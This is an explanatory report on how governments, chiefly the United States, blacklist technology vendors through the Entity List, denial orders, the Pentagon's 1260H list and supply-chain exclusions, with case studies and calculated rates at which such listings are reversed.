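# How often and how fast governments reverse blacklistings of technology vendors

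## The ways a government blacklists a vendor, and what counts as reversal

Blacklisting is any formal government act that bars or restricts dealings with a named vendor. The United States has blacklisted technology companies through export controls, purchasing rules, telecoms regulation and acts of Congress. Other governments also keep lists, such as the Chinese commerce ministry's "unreliable entity list" of foreign firms. Some exclusions have ended within months and others have lasted most of a decade, partly because governments use different legal routes.

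ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, are near opposite ends of that range. The US Department of Commerce cut ZTE off from American exports on 15 April 2018 and ended the ban 89 days later, on 13 July, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). In May 2019 Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to ship American goods to, and Huawei is still on it in December 2026. Commerce had banned ZTE for breaking an earlier settlement, so a new settlement could end the ban, but Huawei had no such settlement to replace. Diplomacy also played a part, as ZTE's new settlement followed talks between President Trump and the Chinese government, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

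### The American instruments

Export restrictions stop sellers from supplying the vendor. Procurement restrictions stop government agencies, and often their contractors, from buying what the vendor makes. A few restrictions also apply to private buyers inside the United States. A vendor can be subject to just one of these restrictions or to nearly all of them.

| Instrument | What it forbids | Who imposes it | Who can undo it | Does it expire? | Where a challenge goes |
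|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports of US-controlled items to the listed party without a licence | An interagency committee that Commerce chairs, by majority | The same committee, unanimously; on escalation, the president | No | Federal district court, on narrow grounds |
| Denial order | Dealings in US-controlled exports that breach the order's terms | Commerce | Commerce | Usually, after a set term | Commerce's own hearing process, then federal court; a vendor that settles normally waives this |
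| 1260H list | Pentagon contracts with listed "Chinese military companies" | Secretary of defense | Secretary of defense | No; the Pentagon updates it yearly | Federal district court |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Use of the vendor in Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Secretary of defense, or of the Army, Navy or Air Force | The same officials | No | Federal district court, unless the official withholds the reasons |
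| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | An agency's purchase of the vendor's technology, directly or through contractors | Head of any executive agency | The agency head, who must review it yearly | The power ends on 31 December 2033 | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |
| Covered List | New US approvals for the equipment, and federal subsidies to buy it | Federal Communications Commission, on others' security findings | The commission, once the finding behind the listing is gone | No | Federal court of appeals |
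| Commerce's foreign-technology power | US transactions in technology linked to a foreign adversary | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of commerce | No set term, but the president must renew the underlying emergency yearly | Federal district court |
| Law naming a company | Whatever Congress writes, most often agency purchases | Congress and the president | Congress; sometimes an agency, by waiver | Only if Congress sets a date | Federal district court, unless the law names another |

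The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began publishing the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes. The grounds have since widened to include activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), and a company can be listed without having broken any export rule. For some listed parties, exporters need a licence for every item under US export rules; for others, only certain items need one. The most common policy on applications is a presumption of denial. The bureau has no authority over imports, so Americans may still buy from a listed company, though the bureau advises caution. The list excludes US persons, so an American AI developer will not appear on it.

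Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's procedures, a committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change one. One department can therefore hold up a removal that all the others want, unless they escalate the dispute, which can go as far as the president.

A denial order is harsher. It takes away a party's export privileges, usually as a penalty for a violation, and Commerce lists the party on a separate Denied Persons List. Baker McKenzie wrote that ZTE, which depended on American components, reportedly had to cease operations under its denial order. The order was due to run until March 2025. Because it punished a specific breach, Commerce could set terms for lifting it.

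The 1260H list is named after a section of the 2021 defence authorisation act. Being listed carried no immediate penalty at first, but Congress has since attached bans to the list one by one (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*). The ban on direct contracts with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, took effect on 30 June 2026, and a year later it will extend to goods and services that include a listed company's products. Since 17 January 2026 contractors have needed a waiver to use a listed company's AI products on Pentagon work, and this rule has applied to Alibaba and Baidu since the Pentagon added them to the list on 8 June. Other bans cover 3D printers, computers and, soon, biotechnology. A vendor that gets off the list therefore escapes several bans at once, which makes a successful challenge more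 valuable.

Two statutes allow a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Only the Pentagon can use one of them, section 3252 of title 10. The defense secretary or a service secretary must find in writing that excluding the source is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the danger must come from "an adversary". The section, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, sets no end date and requires no periodic review. In December 2024, Congress made the power easier to use by no longer requiring a joint recommendation from two senior officials based on an intelligence risk assessment. If the official also uses the power to withhold the reasons, that action cannot be reviewed in a bid protest or in federal court.

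Any executive agency can use section 4713 of title 41, which dates from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology in general, and the risk may come from "any person". The vendor ordinarily gets notice and thirty days to reply before the agency acts, but an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest may act first and hear from the vendor afterwards. The agency head must also review every determination once a year and amend exclusions as appropriate, which creates a regular opportunity for reversal that section 3252 does not provide.

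The expiry date in section 4713 matters less than it might seem, because it ends the power to order new exclusions but leaves open what happens to existing ones. Congress first set the power to lapse in 2023, five years after enactment, then in 2022 extended it to the end of 2033.

Under the U.S. Code, a vendor can contest a section 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, with any further appeal going to the Supreme Court. It cannot bring the challenge before an administrative body. Section 3252 does not assign challenges to a particular court. The Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, so the company had to sue in two places.

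The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, puts equipment on the Covered List based on security findings by Congress or national security agencies, so a vendor seeking removal has to start with whoever made the finding. Commerce's power over foreign technology comes from a May 2019 executive order on equipment and services from "foreign adversaries", which it used in June 2024 to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Congress can also name a vendor in a statute, as it did with Kaspersky in 2017, Huawei and ZTE in 2018 and TikTok in 2024. No agency can repeal such a law, so the vendor has to persuade both chambers and, normally, the president.

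### Grades of reversal

Formal removal means that the government withdraws the listing or order, Congress repeals the law, or a court sets the act aside in a final judgment. For example, a rule in the Federal Register (2017) removed ZTE Corporation and its affiliate ZTE Kangxun from the Entity List, where Commerce had put them a year earlier, before the 2018 ban. Removal from the Entity List lifts only the extra licence requirement that came with the listing, so exporters still need any other licence required for the product or its destination.

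A court ruling settles how a case should count only once it is final, meaning the litigation has ended. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel upheld Anthropic's section 4713 exclusion by 2–1 on 25 September 2026. The company filed a further petition on 13 October, so the panel's ruling doesn't yet settle how to count the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judges that the full court will probably rehear it.

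In a suspension, the blacklisting formally remains in place, but a court order, a licence or an official delay temporarily stops it from operating. For example, China's commerce ministry put 11 American firms on its unreliable entity list on 4 April 2025, barring them from trade connected with China and from new investment there. It later suspended the measures, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The firms are still on the list, and Chinese companies may apply for approval to deal with them. Unlike after a removal, the ban returns if nobody acts before the suspension's end date.

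A preliminary injunction only blocks a government act while the lawsuit over it continues, so it is not a removal either. It is often the first relief a vendor gets, and counting it as a removal makes removals look faster than they are.

In a partial relaxation, the ban remains but the government licenses some dealings under it. While ZTE worked through the conditions of its 2018 settlement, the US Commerce Department authorised continued support for the company's existing networks and phones but kept the denial order in force.

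Suspension and partial relaxation can be hard to tell apart, as ZTE's earlier time on the Entity List shows. Commerce listed four ZTE entities on 8 March 2016 and gave two of them a temporary general licence sixteen days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) wrote the licence into their entry without amending the list itself. The licence put the two companies back under the rules that had applied before 8 March, and Commerce extended it four times, the last time in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2017). For those two companies, the listing was suspended for nearly all of its 386 days. For ZTE as a whole, the licence was a partial relaxation, because the other two entities remained under the full restriction. Measuring only the time from listing to removal would give thirteen months of exclusion, although the main companies were fully restricted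 for only about two weeks.

Practical return means that the government buys from the vendor again, or that trade with it resumes. It may not match the vendor's legal status. An agency with a waiver may keep using a blacklisted vendor's product, while a vendor whose exclusion is voided in court can still sell nothing, because the judge does not order any contracting officer to sign a new contract. Practical return is the grade of reversal that matters to customers who want to know when they can use a product again, but it is the hardest to assign a date to because governments do not officially announce it.

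### Relisting, and three true answers about one vendor

Relisting happens when the government blacklists a vendor again after a removal, under the same instrument or another. ZTE left the Entity List on 29 March 2017 and came under a denial order 382 days later. Commerce did not need a new case, because the earlier settlement included a suspended denial order, which Commerce activated in April 2018, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In the settlement that ended the second ban, ZTE accepted ten years of outside compliance monitoring and another suspended denial order for the same period, according to WorldECR's *US Department of Commerce terminates denial order for ZTE*. A removal on such terms still counts as a reversal, but it is easier to undo than one without conditions.

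Other branches of government can also relist a vendor. When Commerce lifted its export ban on ZTE in July 2018, members of both parties in Congress were already backing legislation to restore it. That effort failed, but on 13 August, a month after the ban ended, the president signed a defence act that barred federal agencies from buying equipment from vendors including ZTE and Huawei. The telecoms regulator put both companies on its Covered List in 2021.

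ZTE's blacklisting has been reversed for exports but not for federal purchasing. Commerce took the main companies off the Entity List in 2017, then cut off the same exports again in April 2018 with a denial order, which it terminated later that year. The 2018 act still restricts federal purchasing. The answer therefore depends on the instrument, the grade of reversal and the date, and a forecasting question that does not name them can have more than one correct answer.

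### Measuring how often it happens

The annual removal rate is the number of removals divided by the total years that all listed vendors spent on the list in the period counted. Suppose ten vendors go on a list together, one leaves after two years, another after three, and the other eight are still there at the end of year five:

The vendors spent a total of 2 + 3 + (8 × 5) = 45 vendor-years on the list. With 2 removals, the annual removal rate is 2 ÷ 45 = 0.044, or about 4.4%.

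The share of vendors removed, two in ten, ignores how long each vendor was listed, so it cannot fairly compare the Entity List, which is nearly thirty years old, with a list begun in 2021. The two vendors that left had been listed for an average of two and a half years, but that average looks short only because it excludes the eight that were still listed when the count ended. Those eight are censored cases, meaning that nobody yet knows how long they will stay. Dividing removals by vendor-years includes the time they have been listed so far. This rate treats every year on a list alike, though a vendor's chance of removal may be quite different in its first months than in its eighth year.

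The result also depends on whether one counts vendors or individual entries. Entity List restrictions apply to a listed company's branches but not automatically to its separately incorporated subsidiaries, so Commerce lists subsidiaries individually. Huawei's 2019 listing covered the parent and 68 affiliates. Steptoe's *BIS Adds Four ZTE Entities to the Entity List* records four entries for ZTE, three in China and one in Iran. When Commerce removed two of the four in March 2017, it also added the company's former chief executive, Shi Lirong, according to WSGR's *ZTE Corporation to Be Removed from Entity List* (2017). A count by vendor would show one listing and one removal, while a count by entry would show four listings, two removals and a new addition.

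The number of entries can also exceed the number of parties when one party has addresses in several countries. A separate Entity List rule from the same day removed "seven persons under ten entries" because some of the seven were listed under more than one country (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2017). Aliases are listed within a main entry and share its terms, so counting names gives a higher total than counting entries. Some entries name no company, because the Bureau can list an address alone where it sees a high risk that goods will be diverted.

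On the 1260H list, counting entries gives a much higher number than counting separate vendors. Kobes and colleagues count 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries among the 65 additions of June 2026. The ten removals in the same update included two companies from the oil group CNOOC, so they were not ten separate vendors either. Removing a subsidiary also does not mean that its parent has left the list.

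A pending rule could widen the gap further by restricting many more companies without adding entries to the list. Commerce issued the rule in September 2025 to extend Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, about when China's suspension for the 11 American firms also ends.

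The corporate family is a better unit than the list entry for measuring how long a vendor stays excluded, because entries from one family tend to be added and removed in a single decision. A removal rate based on entries would count forty subsidiaries of one conglomerate as forty independent cases, and one settlement could make removal look easy across the whole list. The family's removal date is the date its main operating company comes off the list.

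## Getting off the Entity List

Commerce adds many companies to the Entity List and removes very few. In 2025 it added at least 154 names and removed four. Three of those four were Indian nuclear organisations, which it removed for diplomatic reasons. A company can ask to be removed at any time, but few do.

### From request to removal

A listed company starts by sending a written request and supporting evidence to the chair of the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that decides who is on the list. The chair, who comes from Commerce, must pass the request to the other departments. They have 30 days from then to vote unless they all agree to wait longer, according to the export regulations as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The procedure sets no deadline for the chair to circulate the request.

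The company has to persuade the departments that its future conduct will be acceptable. When Commerce removed a Chinese company in November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote that it no longer saw a significant risk that the company would act against American security or foreign policy interests. A company that broke an export rule can still pass this test by changing how it does business.

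Removals need a unanimous vote only inside the committee. A department that loses the vote can escalate the dispute to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. Neither the Advisory Committee nor the Review Board needs to be unanimous. The company has no right to escalate, so it needs a department that will argue its case at a higher level.

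If the committee refuses, Commerce sends the company a letter with the decision, which the procedure does not require it to explain. The decision is final, and the company cannot use the appeals process that Commerce offers for other export decisions. The procedure does not bar the company from asking again.

If the committee agrees, the Bureau publishes the removal as a change to the export regulations. This last step is quick because the change needs no further review by the departments and no public comment. A removal rule of March 2017 took effect on the day of publication, and the one in November 2025 took effect two days before publication.

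A department can also propose a removal without a request from the company. The committee is supposed to check regularly whether the reasons for each listing still apply. Commerce attributed the Indian removals to an interagency review and mentioned no request, so they probably began inside the government.

### How few companies ask

In May 2026 Commerce asked for approval to keep collecting removal requests and estimated that about 20 parties a year would file one, at 15 hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026). The estimate also covers requests to modify an entry and requests about the Unverified List, a separate register of foreign parties whose details American officials could not confirm. Probably fewer than 20 companies a year therefore ask to leave the Entity List.

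Twenty requests a year is a tiny share of the list. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that Commerce has added more than 1,300 Chinese firms since 2013. If all 20 requests came from those firms, about 1.5% of them would make one each year. The true share is lower because the list also includes many companies from Russia, Turkey, Iran and elsewhere.

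The paperwork is unlikely to deter companies from requesting removal. Albertson and his co-authors compared the 2012–2024 accounts of listed and unlisted Chinese firms and found that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Commerce doesn't choose firms at random, so some of that decline may have other causes, but a firm facing even a fraction of it would be willing to spend 15 hours on a request that it expected to succeed. Many listed firms probably expect a refusal. A company that Commerce listed for supplying the Chinese military may also be unable or unwilling to give up that work.

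Others may find it easier to continue under another name. Commerce listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to update the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept renaming itself, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). Albertson and his co-authors could not observe how many listed firms set up new companies to get around the restrictions. They found that listing had no significant effect on firms' solvency ratios, so most listed firms seem to shrink rather than fail, and they stay on the list for years.

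### Counting additions and removals

Commerce announces each change in a separate rule, so yearly totals have to be compiled from the individual rules. Three rules account for most of the early removals: *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017), *Addition of Certain Entities; Removal of Certain Entities* (2018) and *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The 2019 rule also added Huawei and 68 affiliates.

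The additions for 2023 and 2024 come from five rules. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described three of them in *Exports to 49 Entities Restricted*, *Exports Restricted to 26 Entities* and *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*. The Bureau added 123 entities in *Revisions to the Entity List* (2024) and 37 in May 2024. The 2025 figures come from Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which leaves out January's changes, and the Bureau's announcement from that month.

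| Year | Names added | Names removed | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 or more | 9 or more | Seven parties on request; two ZTE companies |
| 2018 | 21 or more | 3 or more | Three parties on request, in Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates |
| 2019 | 86 or more | 3 or more | Three parties on request, in China and the United Arab Emirates |
| 2023 | 49 or more | No count | No count |
| 2024 | About 230 or more | 1 or more | Sandvine |
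| 2025 | 154 or more | 4 | Three Indian nuclear organisations; one Chinese company |
| 2026, to November | 7 or more | 1 or more | One Turkish company |

The count has no data for 2020 to 2022 and only ZTE's own listing for 2016. Its figures before 2025 are minimums taken from individual rules. The removal figures are close to complete for 2025 and for the first half of 2026, when Commerce neither added nor removed anyone. Year-end totals for the whole list are also missing, so the figure of 1,300 Chinese firms serves as a proxy for its size.

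From January 2025 to November 2026, a period of 23 months, Commerce made five known removals:

1,300 names × 23/12 years ≈ 2,490 vendor-years on the list.

5 removals ÷ 2,490 ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2% a year.

Only two of the five removals followed a request, a rate of about 0.08% a year, or one company in 1,250. The list has more than 1,300 names, which makes both this rate and the overall rate too high, but any removals missing from the count would make them too low. Even if Commerce had made twice as many removals, the overall rate would be only 0.4%.

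The 1,300 firms include many subsidiaries, so counting by corporate family would give a smaller denominator. It would also reduce the number of removals to two, because Commerce held the three Indian organisations under a single entry and the Chinese company's Hong Kong affiliate is still listed. If the average family had three listed members, the rate would be 2 ÷ 830, or about 0.24% a year, almost the same as the rate by name.

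Removal counts should exclude corrections to existing entries. In November 2025, Commerce fully removed one entity and deleted six aliases from the Hong Kong affiliate's entry. Counting the aliases as removals would have more than doubled the year's total. Commerce also modifies entries far more often than it removes them. In August 2019, for example, it modified 23 entries and removed three entities.

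Removal seems to have been more common in the late 2010s. Commerce removed at least 15 names from 2017 to 2019, about five a year, compared with between two and three a year since January 2025. The list was much shorter then, so each company's chance of removal must have been at least twice, and probably several times, as high. Using the earlier rate would therefore overstate the chance of removal for a company listed today.

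Of the 21 removals in the table, 15 followed a request, but requests probably seldom succeed. At 20 requests a year, Commerce would have received about 38 between January 2025 and November 2026. With two known removals in that period, one request in 19 would have succeeded. If half of the requests concerned only modifications or the Unverified List, the rate would be closer to one in ten.

### What the removed parties had done

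Commerce gave no specific reasons for the 13 removals on request between 2017 and 2019, beyond saying that it had reviewed the information in the requests. More recent cases are better documented and suggest a few different ways off the list.

The Commerce Department listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment that inspects and filters internet traffic, in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its technology to censor news and target dissidents. The company then began pulling out of dozens of undemocratic countries. On 21 October 2024, about eight months after the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its removal and credited the company's reforms to protect human rights. Sandvine could give up the customers that had led to its listing and still have a business, which many listed companies cannot do.

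The United States removed the three Indian organisations, Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, from the list on 15 January 2025, more than 25 years after adding them in the late 1990s and five days before President Biden left office. The removals were meant to make nuclear energy cooperation with India easier, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The announcement mentions no change in the organisations' conduct. Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau, described removals as an incentive for countries to work with the United States. Commerce added 11 Chinese entities to the list the same day.

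Arrow China Electronics Trading, a Chinese arm of the American components distributor Arrow Electronics, had the shortest stay on the list. Commerce listed it in October 2025 together with Arrow's Hong Kong company and removed it about a month later, on 10 November, because of new information about how the Arrow companies were related and their promises to strengthen export compliance. Commerce kept the Hong Kong company on the list, with a presumption that it would deny licences. The decision was partly a correction, since Commerce had attached six aliases to the wrong company.

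Commerce removed Atempo, a Turkish company, from the Entity List on 21 August 2026, according to Learn Laws' *U.S. Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity From Export Control Entity List* (2026). It had listed the company about eleven months earlier, in September 2025, for diverting American goods to Russia (International Trade Insights, 2025). The committee acted on information in a removal request, but Commerce did not publish that information.

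Companies seem to have the best chance of leaving the list soon after they are added. Sandvine, Arrow China and Atempo all left within a year, and ZTE's main companies left after 386 days. Of the 154 names Commerce added in 2025, it removed at least two (1.3%) within a year, more than six times the annual rate for the whole list. Two cases are very few to base a rate on. But the only names known to have left since January 2025 after more than a year on the list are the three Indian ones, which Commerce removed in a single diplomatic decision.

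Early removal is plausible for a company that Commerce listed on thin or mistaken information, or one that can quickly drop the business that caused the problem. For a company that has been listed for several years and fits neither description, the best chance of removal may be a change in relations between governments.

### Why courts seldom help

None of the removals in the table came from a court order. Companies can normally challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set the decision aside if it is arbitrary or lacks support in the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the Entity List, exempts Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption prevents such lawsuits, and Commerce also relies on it to publish listings without public comment.

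In July 2020 Commerce listed Changji Esquel Textile, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong shirt maker Esquel, over allegations of forced labour that the company denied. The subsidiary, which spun cotton in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, sued a year later. A federal district judge in Washington refused to block the listing in October 2021, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022).

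Because of the exemption, the court considered only whether Commerce had clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it, which is much harder for a company to prove than that the evidence was inadequate. Esquel argued that the law did not allow listings over human rights abuses. The judges disagreed because the law covers threats to American foreign policy, and the government can treat human rights as part of that policy.

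Entity List decisions are exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a listed company has few arguments in court even if Commerce has its facts wrong. It can claim that the listing violates the Constitution, but foreign companies with little presence in the United States have weak constitutional protection. Asking the End-User Review Committee for removal is therefore more realistic than suing. The Pentagon's 1260H list has no such exemption, so companies on it can ask a judge to examine the evidence.

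### Trading under a licence

A company can stay on the list and still receive American goods if Commerce grants its suppliers licences. The best-known licensing figures cover Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which Commerce listed in December 2020. They come from Commerce data for 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021.

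| Customer | Share of licence applications approved | Licences approved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 69% | 113 | $61 billion |
| SMIC | Over 90% | 188 | Nearly $42 billion |

These figures may make both listings look weaker than they were. An exporter may use only part of a licence, or none of it, so the dollar values are upper limits on trade. The approval shares leave out sales for which suppliers never applied because they expected a refusal or did not want the trouble. They are also a poor guide to the treatment of the most advanced goods, because a high approval rate for older technology is compatible with a tight ban on the newest. For sales to SMIC, Commerce presumed denial only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and it considered most other applications case by case.

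Commerce can also revoke licences, as it did in May 2024 with some of those that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to supply Huawei. For forecasting, a licence therefore counts as a partial relaxation that may not last.

Suppliers who sell to listed companies without a licence risk large fines. Commerce fined the German engineering group Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 because two of its German subsidiaries had sold sensors and software to Huawei, according to Miller & Chevalier. The goods came from German plants that used equipment based on American technology, so the sales needed American licences. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments from South Korea to a customer that Commerce had listed. Six of the seven export enforcement actions that the Bureau had taken in 2026 by late June involved the Entity List,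 according to Koren and Spicher.

### A pause in new listings

Koren and Spicher calculated in June 2026 that Commerce had added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but had added none for at least eight months after a rule in October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Commerce had resumed additions by 23 November 2026, when it filed a rule listing the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). If it added no companies in between, the gap lasted more than thirteen months.

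Koren and Spicher connect the pause to the meeting between President Trump and President Xi in Busan in October 2025, after which Commerce held back export control actions affecting China. Miller & Chevalier also point to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Commerce stopped listing companies in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates too, which diplomacy with China alone would not explain, so staffing probably played some part. In November 2026 Commerce listed seven companies, all outside China, in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

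Commerce listed those seven because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing chips to unauthorised users, but the rule contains no finding that they had done so. This may make it harder for them to get off the list, because proving that a risk has gone away can be harder than disproving an accusation.

The pause did not ease restrictions on companies already on the list. Suppliers still needed licences to sell to them and still paid penalties for selling without one. Removals continued at their usual slow pace, with Arrow China leaving in November 2025 and Atempo in August 2026. Koren and Spicher argue that a list without new names becomes less effective over time because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. A long pause can therefore make the restrictions easier to evade without bringing any listed company closer to removal.

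Commerce's suspension of the affiliates rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed parties, gave relief to many more companies than removals did. The rule had been in force for only about six weeks. Koren and Spicher put the number of companies affected in China alone at about 20,000. These companies had no entries of their own, so counts of removals do not include them, and their relief lasts only as long as the suspension.

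The one-year suspension may have had less practical effect than one would expect from the number of companies. The Bureau estimated that it would save exporters only 245 licence applications. Many of the 20,000 companies probably bought little or nothing from the United States, and some suppliers would have stopped selling to them rather than apply for a licence.

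## Challenging the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies in court

At least eight companies have sued over the Pentagon's 1260H list or its predecessor since 2021, and four of them are no longer listed. Three of the four won a preliminary injunction within about two months of suing. The Pentagon also removes companies without being sued, but these are mostly subsidiaries whose parent companies stay on the list.

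### The list and its predecessor

Congress first told the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies in 1998, but the Pentagon published no names until June 2020. That November President Trump barred Americans from investing in the listed companies, which gave the list practical effect. On 14 January 2021, days before he left office, the Pentagon added nine more companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung.

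The 1260H list replaced that list in June 2021. To qualify, a company must do business in the United States and either have certain ties to the Chinese military or state, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor". The first group covers companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the People's Liberation Army or certain state bodies, including SASAC, the commission that holds the Chinese government's shares in its largest companies. The second includes companies that knowingly take state aid through programmes that China's military planners started.

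Congress widened these tests in December 2024. It added "affiliated with" to the ownership test and defined it as "in close formal or informal association". It also required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company.

Listing now brings penalties beyond the Pentagon contracting ban that took effect on 30 June 2026. The Department of Homeland Security has a similar ban for the 2026 fiscal year, and the Pentagon may not hire a firm whose lobbyist also represents a listed company. The ban on buying listed companies' products through other contractors, due in June 2027, will not cover components inside a larger product, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

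### What the yearly review removes

The Pentagon's update of 8 June 2026 left 188 names, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). As the update added 65 names and removed 10, the previous list, of 7 January 2025, must have had about 133. The two lists were 17 months apart:

133 names × 17/12 years ≈ 188 vendor-years (the match with the length of the new list is a coincidence).

10 removals ÷ 188 ≈ 0.053, or about 5% a year.

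That is about 25 times the rate for the Entity List, but it is a poor guide to a company's chance of getting off the list. WilmerHale names all ten removed companies, and at least eight belonged to groups whose parent is still listed in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). Those eight were the two CNOOC companies, three electronics companies under the state group CETC, and one subsidiary each of the shipping group COSCO, the arms maker China South Industries and China National Chemical Engineering.

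The Pentagon said it removed all ten companies because they do not operate in the United States. It did not concede that any of them lacked ties to the Chinese military. Companies with American customers have the most to gain from removal, but they cannot get off the list on those grounds.

Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) notes that several companies moved from being listed as subsidiaries to having their own entries. Anyone comparing the two lists line by line could mistake such a move for a removal.

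WuXi AppTec, a Chinese contract drug developer and manufacturer, is the only company known to have left the list with its whole group since January 2025. It left in November 2026 after suing. One departure in about 267 vendor-years is a rate of 0.4% a year, which is close to the Entity List's rate. The rate is somewhat higher if counted by corporate family. The 5% figure is therefore a suitable starting estimate for a minor subsidiary, while 0.4% is better for a parent company that does not sue.

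### The draft that dropped two chipmakers

The Pentagon had tried to update the list four months earlier. On 13 February 2026 the Federal Register posted a new version that included Alibaba, Baidu and WuXi AppTec but left out YMTC and CXMT, China's two big makers of memory chips. It took the document down about an hour later. According to the Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026), the only explanation was a note that the Pentagon had requested the withdrawal.

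The Washington Times (2026) counted 12 removals in the February draft and 10 in June. The two chipmakers account for the difference. WilmerHale also describes their return as the main substantive change between the two versions.

Nobody has explained publicly why the Pentagon dropped YMTC and CXMT or why it changed its mind. YMTC had sued over its listing in December 2025, but CXMT is not known to have sued, so litigation alone would not explain both removals. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, said he hoped the omission was an error, according to the news report *US Withdraws List of Chinese Firms Linked to Military*. It would have been odd to drop two chipmakers while adding companies as important to Chinese AI as Alibaba and Baidu. The administration was trying not to antagonise Beijing before a summit planned for the spring, which may have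 been a factor.

Neither chipmaker left the list, because the draft never took effect. Anyone who resolved a forecasting question using the document as first posted would have wrongly recorded two removals.

### The lawsuits

The table shows the known lawsuits over the 1260H list and its predecessor. Xiaomi and Luokung sued over the older list, and the other six sued over the current one.

| Company | Business | Listed | Sued | Rulings | Off the list |
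|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Phones | 14 January 2021 | 29 January 2021 | Injunction, 12 March 2021 | 25 May 2021, by agreed court order |
| Luokung | Mapping | 14 January 2021 | March 2021 | Injunction, 5 May 2021 | June 2021, when the 1260H list replaced the old one |
| AMEC | Chipmaking equipment | 31 January 2024 | August 2024 | None | December 2024 |
| Hesai | Laser sensors for cars | 31 January 2024 | May 2024 | Lost, 11 July 2025; won on appeal, 18 August 2026 | No; removed and relisted on 15 October 2024 |
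| DJI | Drones | October 2022 | October 2024 | Lost, 26 September 2025; partly won on appeal, 14 August 2026 | No |
| YMTC | Memory chips | 31 January 2024 | December 2025 | None known | No; kept on the list in June 2026 |
| WuXi AppTec | Drug development | 8 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Injunction, 7 August 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud and AI | 8 June 2026 | 23 June 2026 | None known | No removal known |

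In January 2021, the Pentagon added AMEC and eight other companies to the predecessor of its 1260H list. AMEC was not on the 1260H list when it began. The Pentagon listed it again in 2024 and removed it that December, four months after AMEC sued and before any judge had ruled.

Alibaba sued in California, where it can more easily point to its American business partners but the Washington appeals court's rulings are not binding. The company said it was losing backers in the United States because of the listing (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*).

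### What a judge looks for

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the judge reviews whether the Pentagon's decision was "arbitrary and capricious" rather than deciding afresh whether the company serves the Chinese military. A decision fails that test if, for instance, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts.

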